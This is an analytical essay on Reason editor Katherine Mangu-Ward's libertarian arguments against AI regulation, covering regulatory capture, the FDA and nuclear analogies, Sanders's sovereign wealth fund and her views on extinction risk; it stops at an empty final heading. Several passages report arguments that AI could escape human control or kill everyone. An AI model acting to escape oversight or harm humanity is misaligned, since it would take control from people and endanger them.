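# Katherine Mangu-Ward's libertarian case against regulating AI

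## Who Katherine Mangu-Ward is and how Reason argues about regulation

Katherine Mangu-Ward is an American journalist and the editor in chief of Reason, a libertarian magazine and website. Libertarians favour a small state that leaves people free to trade, speak and experiment. Mangu-Ward applies that view to artificial intelligence, welcoming the technology and opposing new government agencies, licences and mandates for it. She is not an AI researcher, and her case draws mostly on arguments about how governments and industries behave, which libertarians developed in earlier debates over liquor laws, airlines and nuclear power.

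### Her career and the editor's job

Mangu-Ward studied philosophy and political science at Yale and edited the Yale Free Press, a student paper with backing from the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, a conservative educational group. After she graduated, according to ISI, the institute gave her a year-long fellowship at The Weekly Standard, a neoconservative magazine. She had already worked at Reason as an intern, in 2000. At the Standard she checked facts and then reported, and she later told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that she had been the "token libertarian" there: its editor, Bill Kristol, would wander past her desk to ask whether she really wanted heroin legal. (She did.)

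She also worked at The New York Times before returning to Reason in 2006. She became managing editor in 2011, and in June 2016 Reason named her editor in chief, starting with that October's issue (Reason, 2016). At first she ran only the print magazine, but around its fiftieth anniversary its publisher also put her in charge of the website and video operation (Reason Foundation, *Katherine Mangu-Ward Named Editor in Chief of Reason*). This matters here because much of what Reason has published on AI law appeared online. Her Reason biography highlights cover stories defending plastic bags, arguing that you almost certainly shouldn't vote, and welcoming "our new robot overlords" in a 2015 essay on automation.

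Reason is a small monthly magazine, founded in 1968 and published by the Reason Foundation, a nonprofit education and research organisation. Reason (2023) told advertisers that it had a print and digital circulation of 52,000 and about 3 million website visits a month. Of the site's visitors, 69 percent called themselves libertarian, 21 percent conservative and 5 percent liberal (the categories overlap). So Mangu-Ward writes mainly for people who already distrust regulators, and she can assume premises that she would have to defend in a general newspaper.

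A small readership can still have some political weight. In the same figures, 59 percent of visitors had contacted an elected official directly about an issue. Mangu-Ward told Juliette Sellgren (2024), in *Katherine Mangu-Ward on AI*, that ten phone calls to a congressman's office can at least make him consider a point of view, and that such calls sway congressmen more easily than any amount of polling. She called this a "statistically insane" way to form policy.

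In that conversation, which Sellgren recorded on 24 April 2024 for her podcast The Great Antidote, Mangu-Ward also described her work as editor in chief. She thinks her skill at improving manuscripts has levelled off, and she finds it harder to manage people and decide what the magazine should cover and why. She said she had read, thought about and asked questions about everything in the magazine. For a special issue, she does more of the thinking beforehand, working out what "the Reason take" on the subject is and which questions follow from the magazine's worldview. The June 2024 issue on AI, which was the occasion for the interview, was a special issue, so its articles reflect her choices to some degree even when other people wrote them.

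Reason has a house outlook that leaves room for disagreement. In 2016, Mangu-Ward described the magazine to Poynter as a big tent with no interest in deciding who counts as a libertarian, and insisted that it would never be an organ of the Libertarian Party. She said its unifying interest was in political structures that leave people the most choice and room for "experiments in living".

Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that on AI she is "a dilettante and an amateur". But she said many of the questions people ask about AI are about public policy and the relationship between the state and innovation, where she does claim some expertise. Her career spent watching agencies is relevant to whether a new AI agency would end up serving the companies it regulates, but it helps much less in judging how likely AI is to escape human control. The two questions are hard to separate, because a clumsy regulator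 might still be worth having if the danger were large enough.

### The arguments Reason brings to regulation

A handful of ideas turn up again and again when Reason's writers discuss AI, and all of them come from older disputes.

The precautionary principle is the rule that a government may restrict a new technology until its makers show it is safe, even where the evidence of harm is speculative. Libertarians dislike it because it guards against approving dangerous products but ignores the harm of blocking useful ones. That harm is less visible than the victims and hearings that follow a dangerous product, because the people a blocked product would have helped never find out. Their favourite example is nuclear power. After a few frightening accidents, the United States made reactors so hard to build that it largely stopped building them and kept burning coal, whose smoke kills people every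 year without making headlines. Mangu-Ward called this a critical error when she talked to Sellgren.

Defenders of precaution have examples too. Doctors warned against lead in petrol in the 1920s, but proof took decades to accumulate, and children breathed the exhaust in the meantime. Anecdotes can't settle the disagreement, which is over which mistake is more likely and which is easier to undo. The answer can vary by technology.

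Libertarians usually prefer punishing proven harm to taking precautions. They would let people sell a product and, if it injures somebody, have the courts make the seller pay. A judge looking back at an injury knows what happened, while an official deciding in advance has to guess. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the precautionary approach by requiring companies to get permission before they sell a new drug. Emilia Javorsky holds that agency up as a model in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. She is a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and she begins with Clark Stanley, a travelling salesman who sold snake oil as a cure around 1900. Mangu-Ward (2024) took the other side in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*.

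Stanley is an awkward example to use in arguing for permission before sale, because the government punished him afterwards, and only weakly, with a $20 fine under a 1906 labelling law. A better example is the Tennessee company that in 1937 dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing it on animals. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and in 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before sale. Lawsuits could only compensate the families after the deaths. Punishment deters harm when victims can trace it to a seller, the seller has enough money to pay for it, and somebody is left to sue. Most products meet those conditions. One of the main disputes between Reason's writers and their opponents is whether the most capable AI models do, since an AI system that caused human extinction would leave nobody to sue.

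Rent seeking means pursuing profit through favourable rules rather than better products. Bruce Yandle gives a thirteenth-century example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to match the dimensions they already used, so weavers elsewhere had to change theirs.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's leading firms come to shape the rules meant to restrain them. The usual example is American airlines, whose fares and routes were controlled by a federal board until Congress began to deregulate the industry in 1978. Five years later, Yandle wrote that some airline executives missed the shelter of regulated, uniform prices. They had been comfortable under the rules because the rules also kept competitors off their routes.

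When Reason's writers argue about AI, the idea they use most is Yandle's coalition of bootleggers and Baptists. Yandle, an economist, joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators about supply and demand, but many of them already understood it. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He explained this by comparing them to bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally and support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they profit from having no legal competition that day. Baptists support the same laws because they think drinking is wrong, and they supply the moral argument. Regulators are content because a flat ban is easy to administer.

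Reason's video arm interviewed him about the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. According to the contents list in Reason's *The Future of AI Is Helping Us Discover the Past*, the June 2024 issue carried an article billed as showing that AI regulation presents a "Baptists and bootleggers" problem. In the case of AI, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are the large AI companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance departments that a start-up can't.

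The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is good at explaining who will lobby for a law, but it is a weaker guide to whether the law is good. The Baptists might be right that Sunday closing reduces drunkenness, even if it also enriches bootleggers. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a George Washington University working paper that reviews the theory after forty years, finds such coalitions everywhere and adds that the kind of moral argument that wins varies a great deal from one administration to the next. If nearly every regulation has bootleggers behind it, finding some behind an AI bill can't by itself count heavily against the bill. A critic still has to show that the rule would do little for safety, or that the damage to competition would outweigh the safety benefit.

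### The writers she sides with

Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that she is "definitely" a techno-optimist, meaning someone who sees new technology as the main source of human improvement and would welcome it by default. She aligned herself with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023, partly because of the writers it draws on. She said she was already 80 percent of the way to agreeing with a manifesto inspired by Deirdre McCloskey. She also named Virginia Postrel and Marian Tupy, a writer on human progress whom Andreessen quotes at the start of the manifesto.

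Two of these people have ties to Reason. McCloskey, an economic historian, is a contributing editor whose books include *Bourgeois Equality: How Ideas, Not Capital or Institutions, Enriched the World*. Postrel edited Reason through the 1990s. When Mangu-Ward became editor in 2016, her predecessor Matt Welch compared her to Postrel for her sense of wonder at what free markets would produce next.

Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) draws a distinction that explains much of Reason's tone on AI. As *Progress and Its Enemies* quotes it, people can want "stasis", a regulated and engineered world, or "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition. The two sides disagree about whether progress needs a central blueprint. AI Frontiers' *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* applies this distinction to AI and suggests that it captures what critics dislike about AI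 safety proposals much better than the usual split between people who love technology and people who fear it. That seems right about Mangu-Ward. Someone can think AI is quite dangerous and still strongly dislike the idea of an office in Washington deciding how it develops.

Andreessen (2023) makes the most sweeping argument of the group in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says markets beat planning because buyers and sellers have relevant knowledge that never reaches central planners. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder". Mangu-Ward takes a more moderate position in the interview. She wants people to consider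 the opportunity cost of their fear by weighing the good outcomes they can imagine against the bad ones, though she expects them to get the weights wrong.

Andreessen's firm also invests heavily in AI companies. By Yandle's reasoning, that makes him an interested party, just like an AI executive who asks Congress for a licensing scheme. Rent-seeking theory concerns firms that profit from rules, but firms can also profit from the absence of rules, so a reader who is suspicious of one side should be suspicious of the other.

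### Her words and the magazine's

The evidence of what Mangu-Ward thinks about AI varies in reliability. It comes from essays she wrote, interviews and broadcasts, and articles that other people wrote for Reason while she edited it.

Mangu-Ward's signed essays are the best evidence of her views because she chose the subject and the words and had time to revise them. They run from 2015 to *No One Can Control the Future* (Mangu-Ward, 2026), a column in the August/September 2026 issue whose subtitle criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders. Their weakness is that a magazine column is short and has to entertain, so a columnist can leave out an objection that would take three paragraphs to answer.

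In interviews, someone else picks the questions, so Mangu-Ward has to respond to worries she might not have raised in print. But people speak loosely, and transcripts introduce errors (Sellgren's has "Mark" Andreessen and "Marion" Tupy). Reason's podcast The Best of Reason also uses a synthetic copy of her voice to read long articles from the magazine. She told Sellgren that Reason discloses this, but a listener who misses the notice could mistake a colleague's argument for hers.

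Articles by Mangu-Ward's colleagues show the magazine's line and what she was willing to publish, but they are only indirect evidence of her own views. One example is Reason's opposition to SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties and liability on developers of the most capable models. She told Sellgren that she reads everything in the magazine, but she made no such claim about the website, which publishes new articles every day. Her staff also have different worries. She calls the fear that governments will use AI for surveillance "the Ron Bailey concern", after the science correspondent who holds it most strongly. She thinks he is right to be worried, but her name for the concern attributes it to him.

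Posts from The Volokh Conspiracy appear on Reason's website but are not evidence of Reason's position or Mangu-Ward's, because Reason hosts the blog without editing it. Law professors write most of the blog, and its masthead, which appears above *How Often Are Articles in Top Law Reviews Written In Part By AI?* (2026), describes its writers as "often libertarian" and "always independent". The posts that Reason's *Artificial Intelligence Archives* listed for 3 to 10 June 2026 included one from the blog, by the law professor Eugene Volokh, about lawsuits over ChatGPT. They also included pieces by the staff writers Jeff Luse and Elizabeth Nolan Brown, but none by Mangu-Ward.

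## What her signed essays argue, from 2015 to 2026

Mangu-Ward has written about AI only occasionally. She published a long feature on robots and jobs in 2015, two short essays in 2024 and a column about Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026. She doesn't seem to have signed an AI column in 2023 or 2025, although she wrote the first of the 2024 essays at the end of 2023. Reason's *Automation* archive, which goes back to 2017, has one item by her, about a drunken man who attacked a security robot.

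### Robots and jobs

In *The Robot Revolution Is Here*, Mangu-Ward (2015) wrote largely about machines her readers already used. Her robot vacuum cleaner sometimes shut itself in the bathroom and cleaned the same patch of floor until its battery died. She watched her sleeping children through a $99 camera while having dinner next door, and admitted that the camera had taken some work from babysitters. During her laser eye surgery in 2002, the surgeon chatted about where to get a good burger while the machine did the operation. She argued that people had been handing work to machines for years and had adapted.

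Her argument about employment relies mostly on history. In 1961 Time magazine ran a story called "The Automation Jobless", which warned that many new industries no longer hired as many people as they put out of work. President Kennedy asked Congress for a retraining programme, and President Johnson set up a commission on automation. By the time it reported, in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent. Mangu-Ward takes her explanation from Marc Andreessen, who blames such scares on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. If a machine makes something cheaper, customers can spend what they save on other things, which somebody has to make. She adds that nobody can name the new jobs in advance, just as an eighteenth-century farmer could not have imagined IT support.

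She does report the other side, including an Oxford estimate that computers could take over 47 percent of American employment. She also recounts an exchange in which an economist told Andreessen that most people are like horses, with only manual labour to offer. Andreessen replied that he didn't believe it and didn't want to live in a world where it was true. That is a weak answer, because horses did lose their jobs for good once engines could do nearly everything they did. Since the 1960s, machines have taken over some tasks and left people plenty of others, so that record offers little evidence about machines that could also do the jobs displaced workers would move to. People might still find work then, but nothing guarantees it would pay enough to live on.

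In 2024 she went further, telling Sellgren that people should be most excited about AI's effect on employment, because it will replace the bad parts of office jobs first. Her examples were routine writing, which most people do badly, and a tax accountant's paperwork. This claim has some support. Platformer reports that the Google executive James Manyika said automating a task is much easier than automating a whole job, and a 2025 Reason article covers a Northwestern University study in which AI sped up radiologists' documentation by 15.5 percent.

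But the same interview also contains a counterexample. Reason used to pay a "nice lady" to transcribe its recordings. Software now does this tedious part of a journalist's job almost for free, but transcribing was her whole business.

Firms often pay beginners to do tedious work, so software that spares senior staff that work could also leave beginners without a way into the field.

Mangu-Ward also assumes that workers get to shed the parts of their jobs they dislike, but employers usually decide which tasks go. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI disrupted, thinks bosses are using the technology as leverage to deskill them (Bateman and Merchant, 2026, on a Carnegie Endowment podcast).

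### The case against an FDA for AI

Mangu-Ward argues most directly against regulation in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, from the February 2024 issue. She starts by admitting that she doesn't know whether AI will give everyone a four-hour workweek or destroy the economy, and says she is "supremely confident" that nobody else knows either.

Her evidence is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI then went through three chief executives in quick succession and ended up with Altman again. Mangu-Ward took this to show that even the best-informed people disagree about how much AI matters, whether to speed it up or slow it down, and who should be in charge. She asks why anyone would expect politicians to find the way forward before these people do.

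Politicians were trying to regulate AI. BSA, a software industry group, counted 191 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, up 440 percent from 2022. At a Senate hearing that May, senators and witnesses proposed the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency, and Altman called the nuclear commission "a great analogy". Wheeler (2023) quotes him as wanting an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then released a plan with a new regulator, licensing and more liability for developers. Mangu-Ward mentions President Biden's executive order of October 2023 in a single sentence, calling it "sweeping".

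Her main objections to an agency are that it would slow innovation and that it would invite regulatory capture, since a few companies with billions invested and "a huge head start" would benefit from rules written with their input. She quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who points out that the United States got through the digital revolution without a federal internet agency.

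The weakest step in Mangu-Ward's argument is from "nobody knows" to "don't regulate". Suppose a rule would delay or stop some products, at a loss to society of C, and would prevent a disaster that otherwise has probability p and would do damage D. The rule is worth having if p × D is greater than C. Mangu-Ward is right that nobody knows p, but nobody knows C either, and not knowing p is no reason to treat it as zero. Her conclusion needs a further premise, either that mistaken rules are likely to do more damage than a mistaken failure to regulate, or that they are harder to undo. She may well believe both, but she doesn't argue for either in the essay.

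She also demands more foresight from regulators than they need. The FDA makes a company that wants to sell a drug run trials and hand over the results, without predicting where pharmacology is going. An AI agency could put the burden of proof on developers in the same way, and its officials wouldn't need to be cleverer than the people at OpenAI.

The OpenAI crisis is also an odd example for her side. OpenAI had set up its board as a private check on the company, and that check failed within days of the board trying to use it. She quotes Altman saying that people shouldn't trust one company, and certainly not one person, with something so powerful, and adds that they shouldn't trust politicians either. That leaves competition as the check, and she notes that OpenAI's rivals offer different mixtures of safety, profit and speed. Competition works well when customers bear the consequences of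 a bad choice, but it does much less for bystanders.

The essay has little about the FDA, considering its title. Mangu-Ward mentions the agency only as a model that came up at the hearing and never examines its record, parts of which would have helped her argument. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the flow of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. A milder example, from Reason, is spectacle lenses that slow the progression of nearsightedness, which the agency approved in 2025, years after they were available in Europe and Asia. But the record also includes thalidomide, a sedative that FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to clear in 1960 and 1961. Thousands of children were born with malformed limbs in countries that had allowed it.

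A better libertarian argument than Mangu-Ward's starts from how AI differs from a drug. A trial can show whether a drug treats the disease its maker names, but a general AI model has no single use to test. Juan Londono, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes this point about the internet in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), where he writes that no regulator thirty years ago foresaw online shopping or the small businesses built around it. An agency that approved models use by use would block most of the uses nobody had thought of yet. Londono adds that the government can learn about the dangers without licences. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with most of the leading developers to test their models before launch.

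This is a much stronger case because it explains why officials would make worse mistakes with AI than with drugs. It still depends on developers continuing to volunteer and on a free market's mistakes being small enough to correct afterwards. People who want licensing usually doubt the second point most.

Mangu-Ward was more cautious about regulatory capture in conversation than in print. In April 2024 she told Sellgren that Altman's scathing response to accusations of rent seeking made her suspect they were partly true. But she thought rent seeking was not the only reason AI companies were spreading fear, because the technology was too new and "nobody really has a cemented place". Facebook, she said, began asking for rules only once it was well ahead. Her view that no company's place was secure is hard to square with the huge head start she described in her essay. The two claims are compatible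 if the head start was real but fragile, in which case licensing would have made it permanent.

The companies' later actions don't fit the capture story very well. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release AI would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have asked for licences in 2023 because it was good politics and dropped the idea when the politics changed. Bernie Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, says the industry has spent more than $185 million to make sure that the government does nothing. Firms that expected a licensing agency to protect them from competitors would have little reason to spend that money. But companies could still capture an agency once it exists, whoever asked for it, so Mangu-Ward's worry still applies in that form.

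The FDA comparison came back in 2026, this time from a Republican administration. According to Londono, some Trump officials were so alarmed by the release of models that can find and exploit software flaws cheaply, such as Claude Mythos, that they wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". Only a couple of months earlier, the administration had outlined a light-touch policy. Mangu-Ward had treated the danger as a matter of competing guesses about the future, but by then officials were reacting to something AI could already do.

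### The June 2024 AI issue

Four months after the FDA essay, Mangu-Ward introduced Reason's first AI issue with *We Can't Imagine the Future of AI* (2024). She again starts from the idea that nobody can predict what AI will do, but here she finds that uncertainty exciting. She hopes to capture the moment "before regulators have had a chance to screw it up".

She builds the piece around Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had died that March. Vinge popularised the term Singularity for the point when technology outruns human intelligence, and for years he expected it between 2005 and 2030. In a 2007 interview with Reason, he said governments would struggle to block the Singularity but might well pervert it. He also called it perhaps "the most likely of the noncatastrophes" of the century. Mangu-Ward holds up his "imaginative, nonjudgmental vision" as an inspiration. Vinge was gloomier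 than this suggests. She quotes his 1993 lecture on how fast ideas were spreading, but in the same lecture he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome.

She takes a second version of the capture argument from Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. He told Congress in February 2024 that he feared a government monopoly on advanced AI or, more likely, a handful of companies that owed their position to regulators. He argues that because people increasingly get their knowledge through AI, a government that can pressure two or three suppliers can influence what everyone reads. The usual complaint about capture is that customers pay more for worse products. Lukianoff's version is probably the most distinctive argument in the essay, and it doesn't depend on guesses about how capable AI will become.

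The last part comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who says that if people restrict an AI until it does only what they want and can predict, it won't be able to do very much. That trade-off is real, but people can't work out from it alone how much unpredictability to accept. They might accept a lot from a program that writes poems and very little from one that runs a power station.

The rest of the issue was partly an experiment. Reason printed all AI-generated text in blue, which was ChatGPT's answer when the editors asked it for the colour of artificial intelligence. AI tools made nearly all the pictures, and Claude 3 Opus wrote a glossary. According to lists of its contents, Reason titled its article on Baptists and bootleggers "AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism" and ran another on AI doing the paperwork that doctors hate. The AI developer Andrew Mayne argued that the technology could create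 more jobs. An article on military AI included the warning that "bureaucrats in cubicles" will kill more people than Terminator robots will. Jessica Stoya wrote about performers who sell AI copies of themselves, a subject Mangu-Ward raised with Sellgren while discussing the copy of her own voice.

### Bernie Sanders and who should own AI

Sanders has made at least three large proposals about AI, and Mangu-Ward's 2026 column answers only one of them. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres until national safeguards are in place. On 3 September 2026 he called for a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, as reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The September bill would also create a cabinet-level AI agency and a review process for new models, roughly what Mangu-Ward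 had argued against in 2024. Her column came out two months before that bill, and Del Schlangen wrote Reason's reply to it, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

She was criticizing the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders announced at the start of June. Fortune (2026) describes a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies would pay it in shares to a public fund. The government would get votes and board seats, and could block decisions it thought would hurt citizens. Mangu-Ward calls this the worst idea Sanders has ever had.

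Sanders justifies the tax by saying that companies built AI on humanity's collective intelligence, meaning everyone's books, songs, code and conversations. Mangu-Ward compares this with Barack Obama's 2012 remark, "you didn't build that", which she took to mean that the state deserves a share of any success that relied on its roads and schools. She thinks Obama was wrong and that Sanders stretches the argument much further, because the state didn't write the books. "Influence does not create ownership," she says, though she accepts that AI companies' use of intellectual property deserves scrutiny. Under her principle, an author could still sue over a copied book, but the Treasury wouldn't be entitled to half of Anthropic.

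She also blames Republicans. The Trump administration turned federal grants into a stake of roughly 10 percent in Intel and took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives Washington unusual power over its operations. The Cato Institute (2026) likewise argued on 2 June that Trump's deals had prepared the way for Sanders's fund.

Her practical argument is that turning Facebook into a utility might have preserved its lead permanently. In the 2010s, politicians treated Facebook's dominance as permanent, and in 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed regulating the biggest technology platforms as utilities. But Pew Research found that the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022, and in November 2025 a federal court ruled that the government had failed to prove that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had a monopoly.

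It's a good example, but it leaves out Instagram, a major omission because Facebook had bought it in 2012. Pew found that teenagers' use of Instagram rose from 52 to 62 percent over the same years, so many of them were still Meta's customers. But many also went to TikTok, which hardly anyone in Washington had predicted, and the court relied heavily on that competition.

The argument that we can't predict the future is stronger here than it was against an FDA for AI. A safety regulator doesn't need to know which company will win, but a government that takes a half stake in today's leading companies is betting on them. It would lose money whenever a newcomer beat one of them, which would give it a reason to hinder newcomers.

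These objections apply mainly to the voting shares and the board seats, and less to Senator Sanders's wish to distribute the money widely. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, discusses the fund as a possible response to lost jobs. A government could pursue that aim with non-voting shares or an ordinary tax on profits. Two other critics of the plan, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), share the senator's concern about the concentration of power among technology billionaires. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, they consider it the most urgent risk from AI, but think there are better remedies than taking the stock. Mangu-Ward expects competition to reduce the billionaires' power, as she believes it did Facebook's.

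## What she says about AI risk in interviews and on air

Mangu-Ward says little in her essays about whether AI could do something terrible. She discussed it at greatest length in her April 2024 interview with Sellgren, where she was more hesitant than she is in print.

### The opportunity cost of fear

Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that anyone can tell a story in which AI does harm, so people should also tell themselves stories in which it does good, and then weigh the two. One of hers is about school, where a mediocre teacher now spends an hour in front of 37 children and an AI tutor might one day give each child an individual lesson. If a government held back the tutor, the children would keep getting the mediocre lesson, and nobody would count that as harm.

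Mangu-Ward recommends weighing AI's dangers against its benefits, though she thinks people mostly give the dangers too much weight. She believes evolution has wired people to find tales of doom compelling, and that they soon take gains for granted. They hate email, for example, and have forgotten how hard it was to get a group of people together without it. Telling a hopeful story about AI is meant to correct this bias. She also acknowledged the weakness of this approach, saying that you can paint a lovely picture of true communism, but that doesn't make it the best way to organise a society.

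Delaying an AI system can lead to more deaths than it prevents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a medical AI system would save 10,000 lives a year, and a regulator could hold it back for a year of testing. Suppose also that the system has a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 50,000 people before anyone withdrew it, and that testing would be certain to catch the fault. On average, testing would save 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500 lives, but during the delay 10,000 people would die whom the system could have saved.

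Now suppose the fault is much less likely, with a chance of one in 100,000, but could kill all 8 billion people on Earth. The testing then saves 80,000 lives on average, eight times as many as are lost by waiting, without counting everyone who would have been born later. If the fault did kill everyone, nobody would be left to withdraw the product and do better next time.

But this assumes that the testing works. If it removed only a tenth of the danger, it would save 8,000 lives on average, but the delay would lead to 10,000 deaths and would again be a mistake. So the earlier test for a rule, p × D greater than C, should be r × p × D greater than C, where r is the share of the risk that the rule removes. Much of Mangu-Ward's view of extinction depends on r.

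### Extinction

Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that she was "the least well equipped" to judge whether robots will gain sentience and consume everyone's molecules in pursuit of incomprehensible goals. "Maybe I think that could happen," she said. She takes seriously an argument she credits to effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, that even a very small chance of annihilation obliges people to ask whether they can do something now to reduce it. She doesn't think she is fully convinced. She considers the question fair and wants people to keep asking it, but she has little faith in anyone's answers and thinks many of those who claim to have one are "kind of full of beans".

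Her doubt comes from earlier scares. She thought much of what people did to avert the dangers of global warming and nuclear weapons was wasted effort or counterproductive, though she acknowledged that plenty of people would disagree. One counterexample is the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

She also describes a weaker version of the other side's argument. The argument doesn't depend on sentience, because a system could pursue a harmful goal very capably without feeling anything. She also put five "verys" in front of "small chance". Many of the people who worry about AI don't think the chance is tiny, though it is sensible to be suspicious of tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes, because anyone can make up a one-in-a-million disaster. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published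 in January 2024, the median answer put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control at 5 percent. On the Carnegie podcast where Bateman and Merchant talked about jobs, Bateman also interviewed Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI could destroy all humans within our lifetimes and that the United States, China and other countries should jointly stop it.

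At a 5 percent risk, someone would have to distrust remedies very strongly to reject them. In the example above, a delay that removed one ten-thousandth of the danger would save 40,000 lives on average, four times as many as it would lose. Mangu-Ward's best reply would be that r can be negative, meaning a rule might increase the danger, for instance by driving development to a country that takes less care. She hinted at this with the word "counterproductive" but didn't explain how it would happen with AI.

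### Surveillance and frightened builders

She is more confident about a danger from governments. The Ron Bailey concern starts from the fact that there is far more surveillance data than people could ever sort through, which has so far protected their privacy. AI is good at sorting, so that protection is about to disappear. She expects governments to take advantage, as she says China already has with the Uyghurs.

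Sellgren suggested that governments might be too slow and clumsy to watch everyone. Mangu-Ward agreed that they would do it badly, but called this "the coldest comfort". The same clumsiness would spoil good uses of AI too, such as making taxes less of a burden. She wasn't sure how to solve the problem.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, told Yascha Mounk that Anthropic signed a contract with the US Department of Defense in June 2024 for the use of Claude in classified settings, including intelligence gathering and analysis. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow unrestricted use of its models, and the company declined, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026). One company's refusal protects people only until a competitor agrees. A law limiting what officials may do with AI would last longer, and a libertarian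 could consistently support it because it would restrain the state and leave developers alone.

Mangu-Ward's main hesitation, though, is that some of the people who build and sell AI "seem scared of their own creation". She doesn't care at all if Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's Democrats, says AI is scary ("He knows nothing"), but she is inclined to listen to people who work in the field. She doesn't treat their fear as conclusive, and she suspects that rent seeking explains part of it, though not all.

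Mangu-Ward seems right that the fear of AI isn't only rent seeking, since some of the people who voice it have less to gain from regulation. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and the academic Yoshua Bengio also signed it. Altman had a commercial reason to want regulation, but it is hard to find one for Hinton.

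Sellgren asked why these people are still building AI if they are so frightened of it. Each company probably expects a less careful one to build it first. In that case, their fear can be sincere, and competition makes the problem worse. This is a difficulty for Mangu-Ward, who relies on competition to keep AI companies in check.

Bill Maher draws a much stronger conclusion from the same fear. He said on his HBO show Real Time that if the people leading the technology were scared of it, it was time to "shut the whole thing down" until somebody understood what was going on, according to TheWrap's *Bill Maher Slams Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Other Tech Leaders*.

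### Nuclear power

Mangu-Ward thinks nuclear power is the best analogy for AI. In her view, Americans made two errors when they stifled nuclear power with rules. They underestimated the value of cheap, clean energy by orders of magnitude, and they probably failed to see that the technology for containing accidents would keep improving. She said guardrails sound "perfectly innocent" but can lead to worse outcomes than anyone imagined.

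Nuclear power's safety record supports her. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power about 0.03, counting the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis and two fellow economists estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima caused roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution as power stations burned more fossil fuel.

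The evidence on cost supports her case less well. American utilities' orders for new reactors collapsed in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. In a 2020 study of five decades of American construction data, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers made up more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Regulation may well have caused some of the extra supervision, so the two are hard to separate. The study attributed the growing cost of containment buildings only partly to safety rules. In South Korea, which also regulates its reactors, Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that construction costs fell over several decades. So regulation doesn't always stifle an industry. Builders seem to suffer most when designs and rules keep changing, which supports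 having simple, stable rules as much as having none.

A more basic problem with the analogy is that a reactor accident does limited damage. Chernobyl was the worst ever, and in 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that its radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. Engineers survived to study what went wrong. Mangu-Ward's point about safety technology improving depends on people being able to learn from accidents, which they can't do if an accident kills them all or leaves them permanently without control.

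Nuclear weapons may be a better comparison for that kind of danger, and restricting them looks much wiser. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Most governments later signed a treaty against its spread, and only nine countries have it today. Mangu-Ward's analogy works well for AI that can botch a tax return or even crash a car, but applying it to the AI that Soares worries about assumes that the damage would have a limit, which is what he and she disagree about.

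### "This time it's not different"

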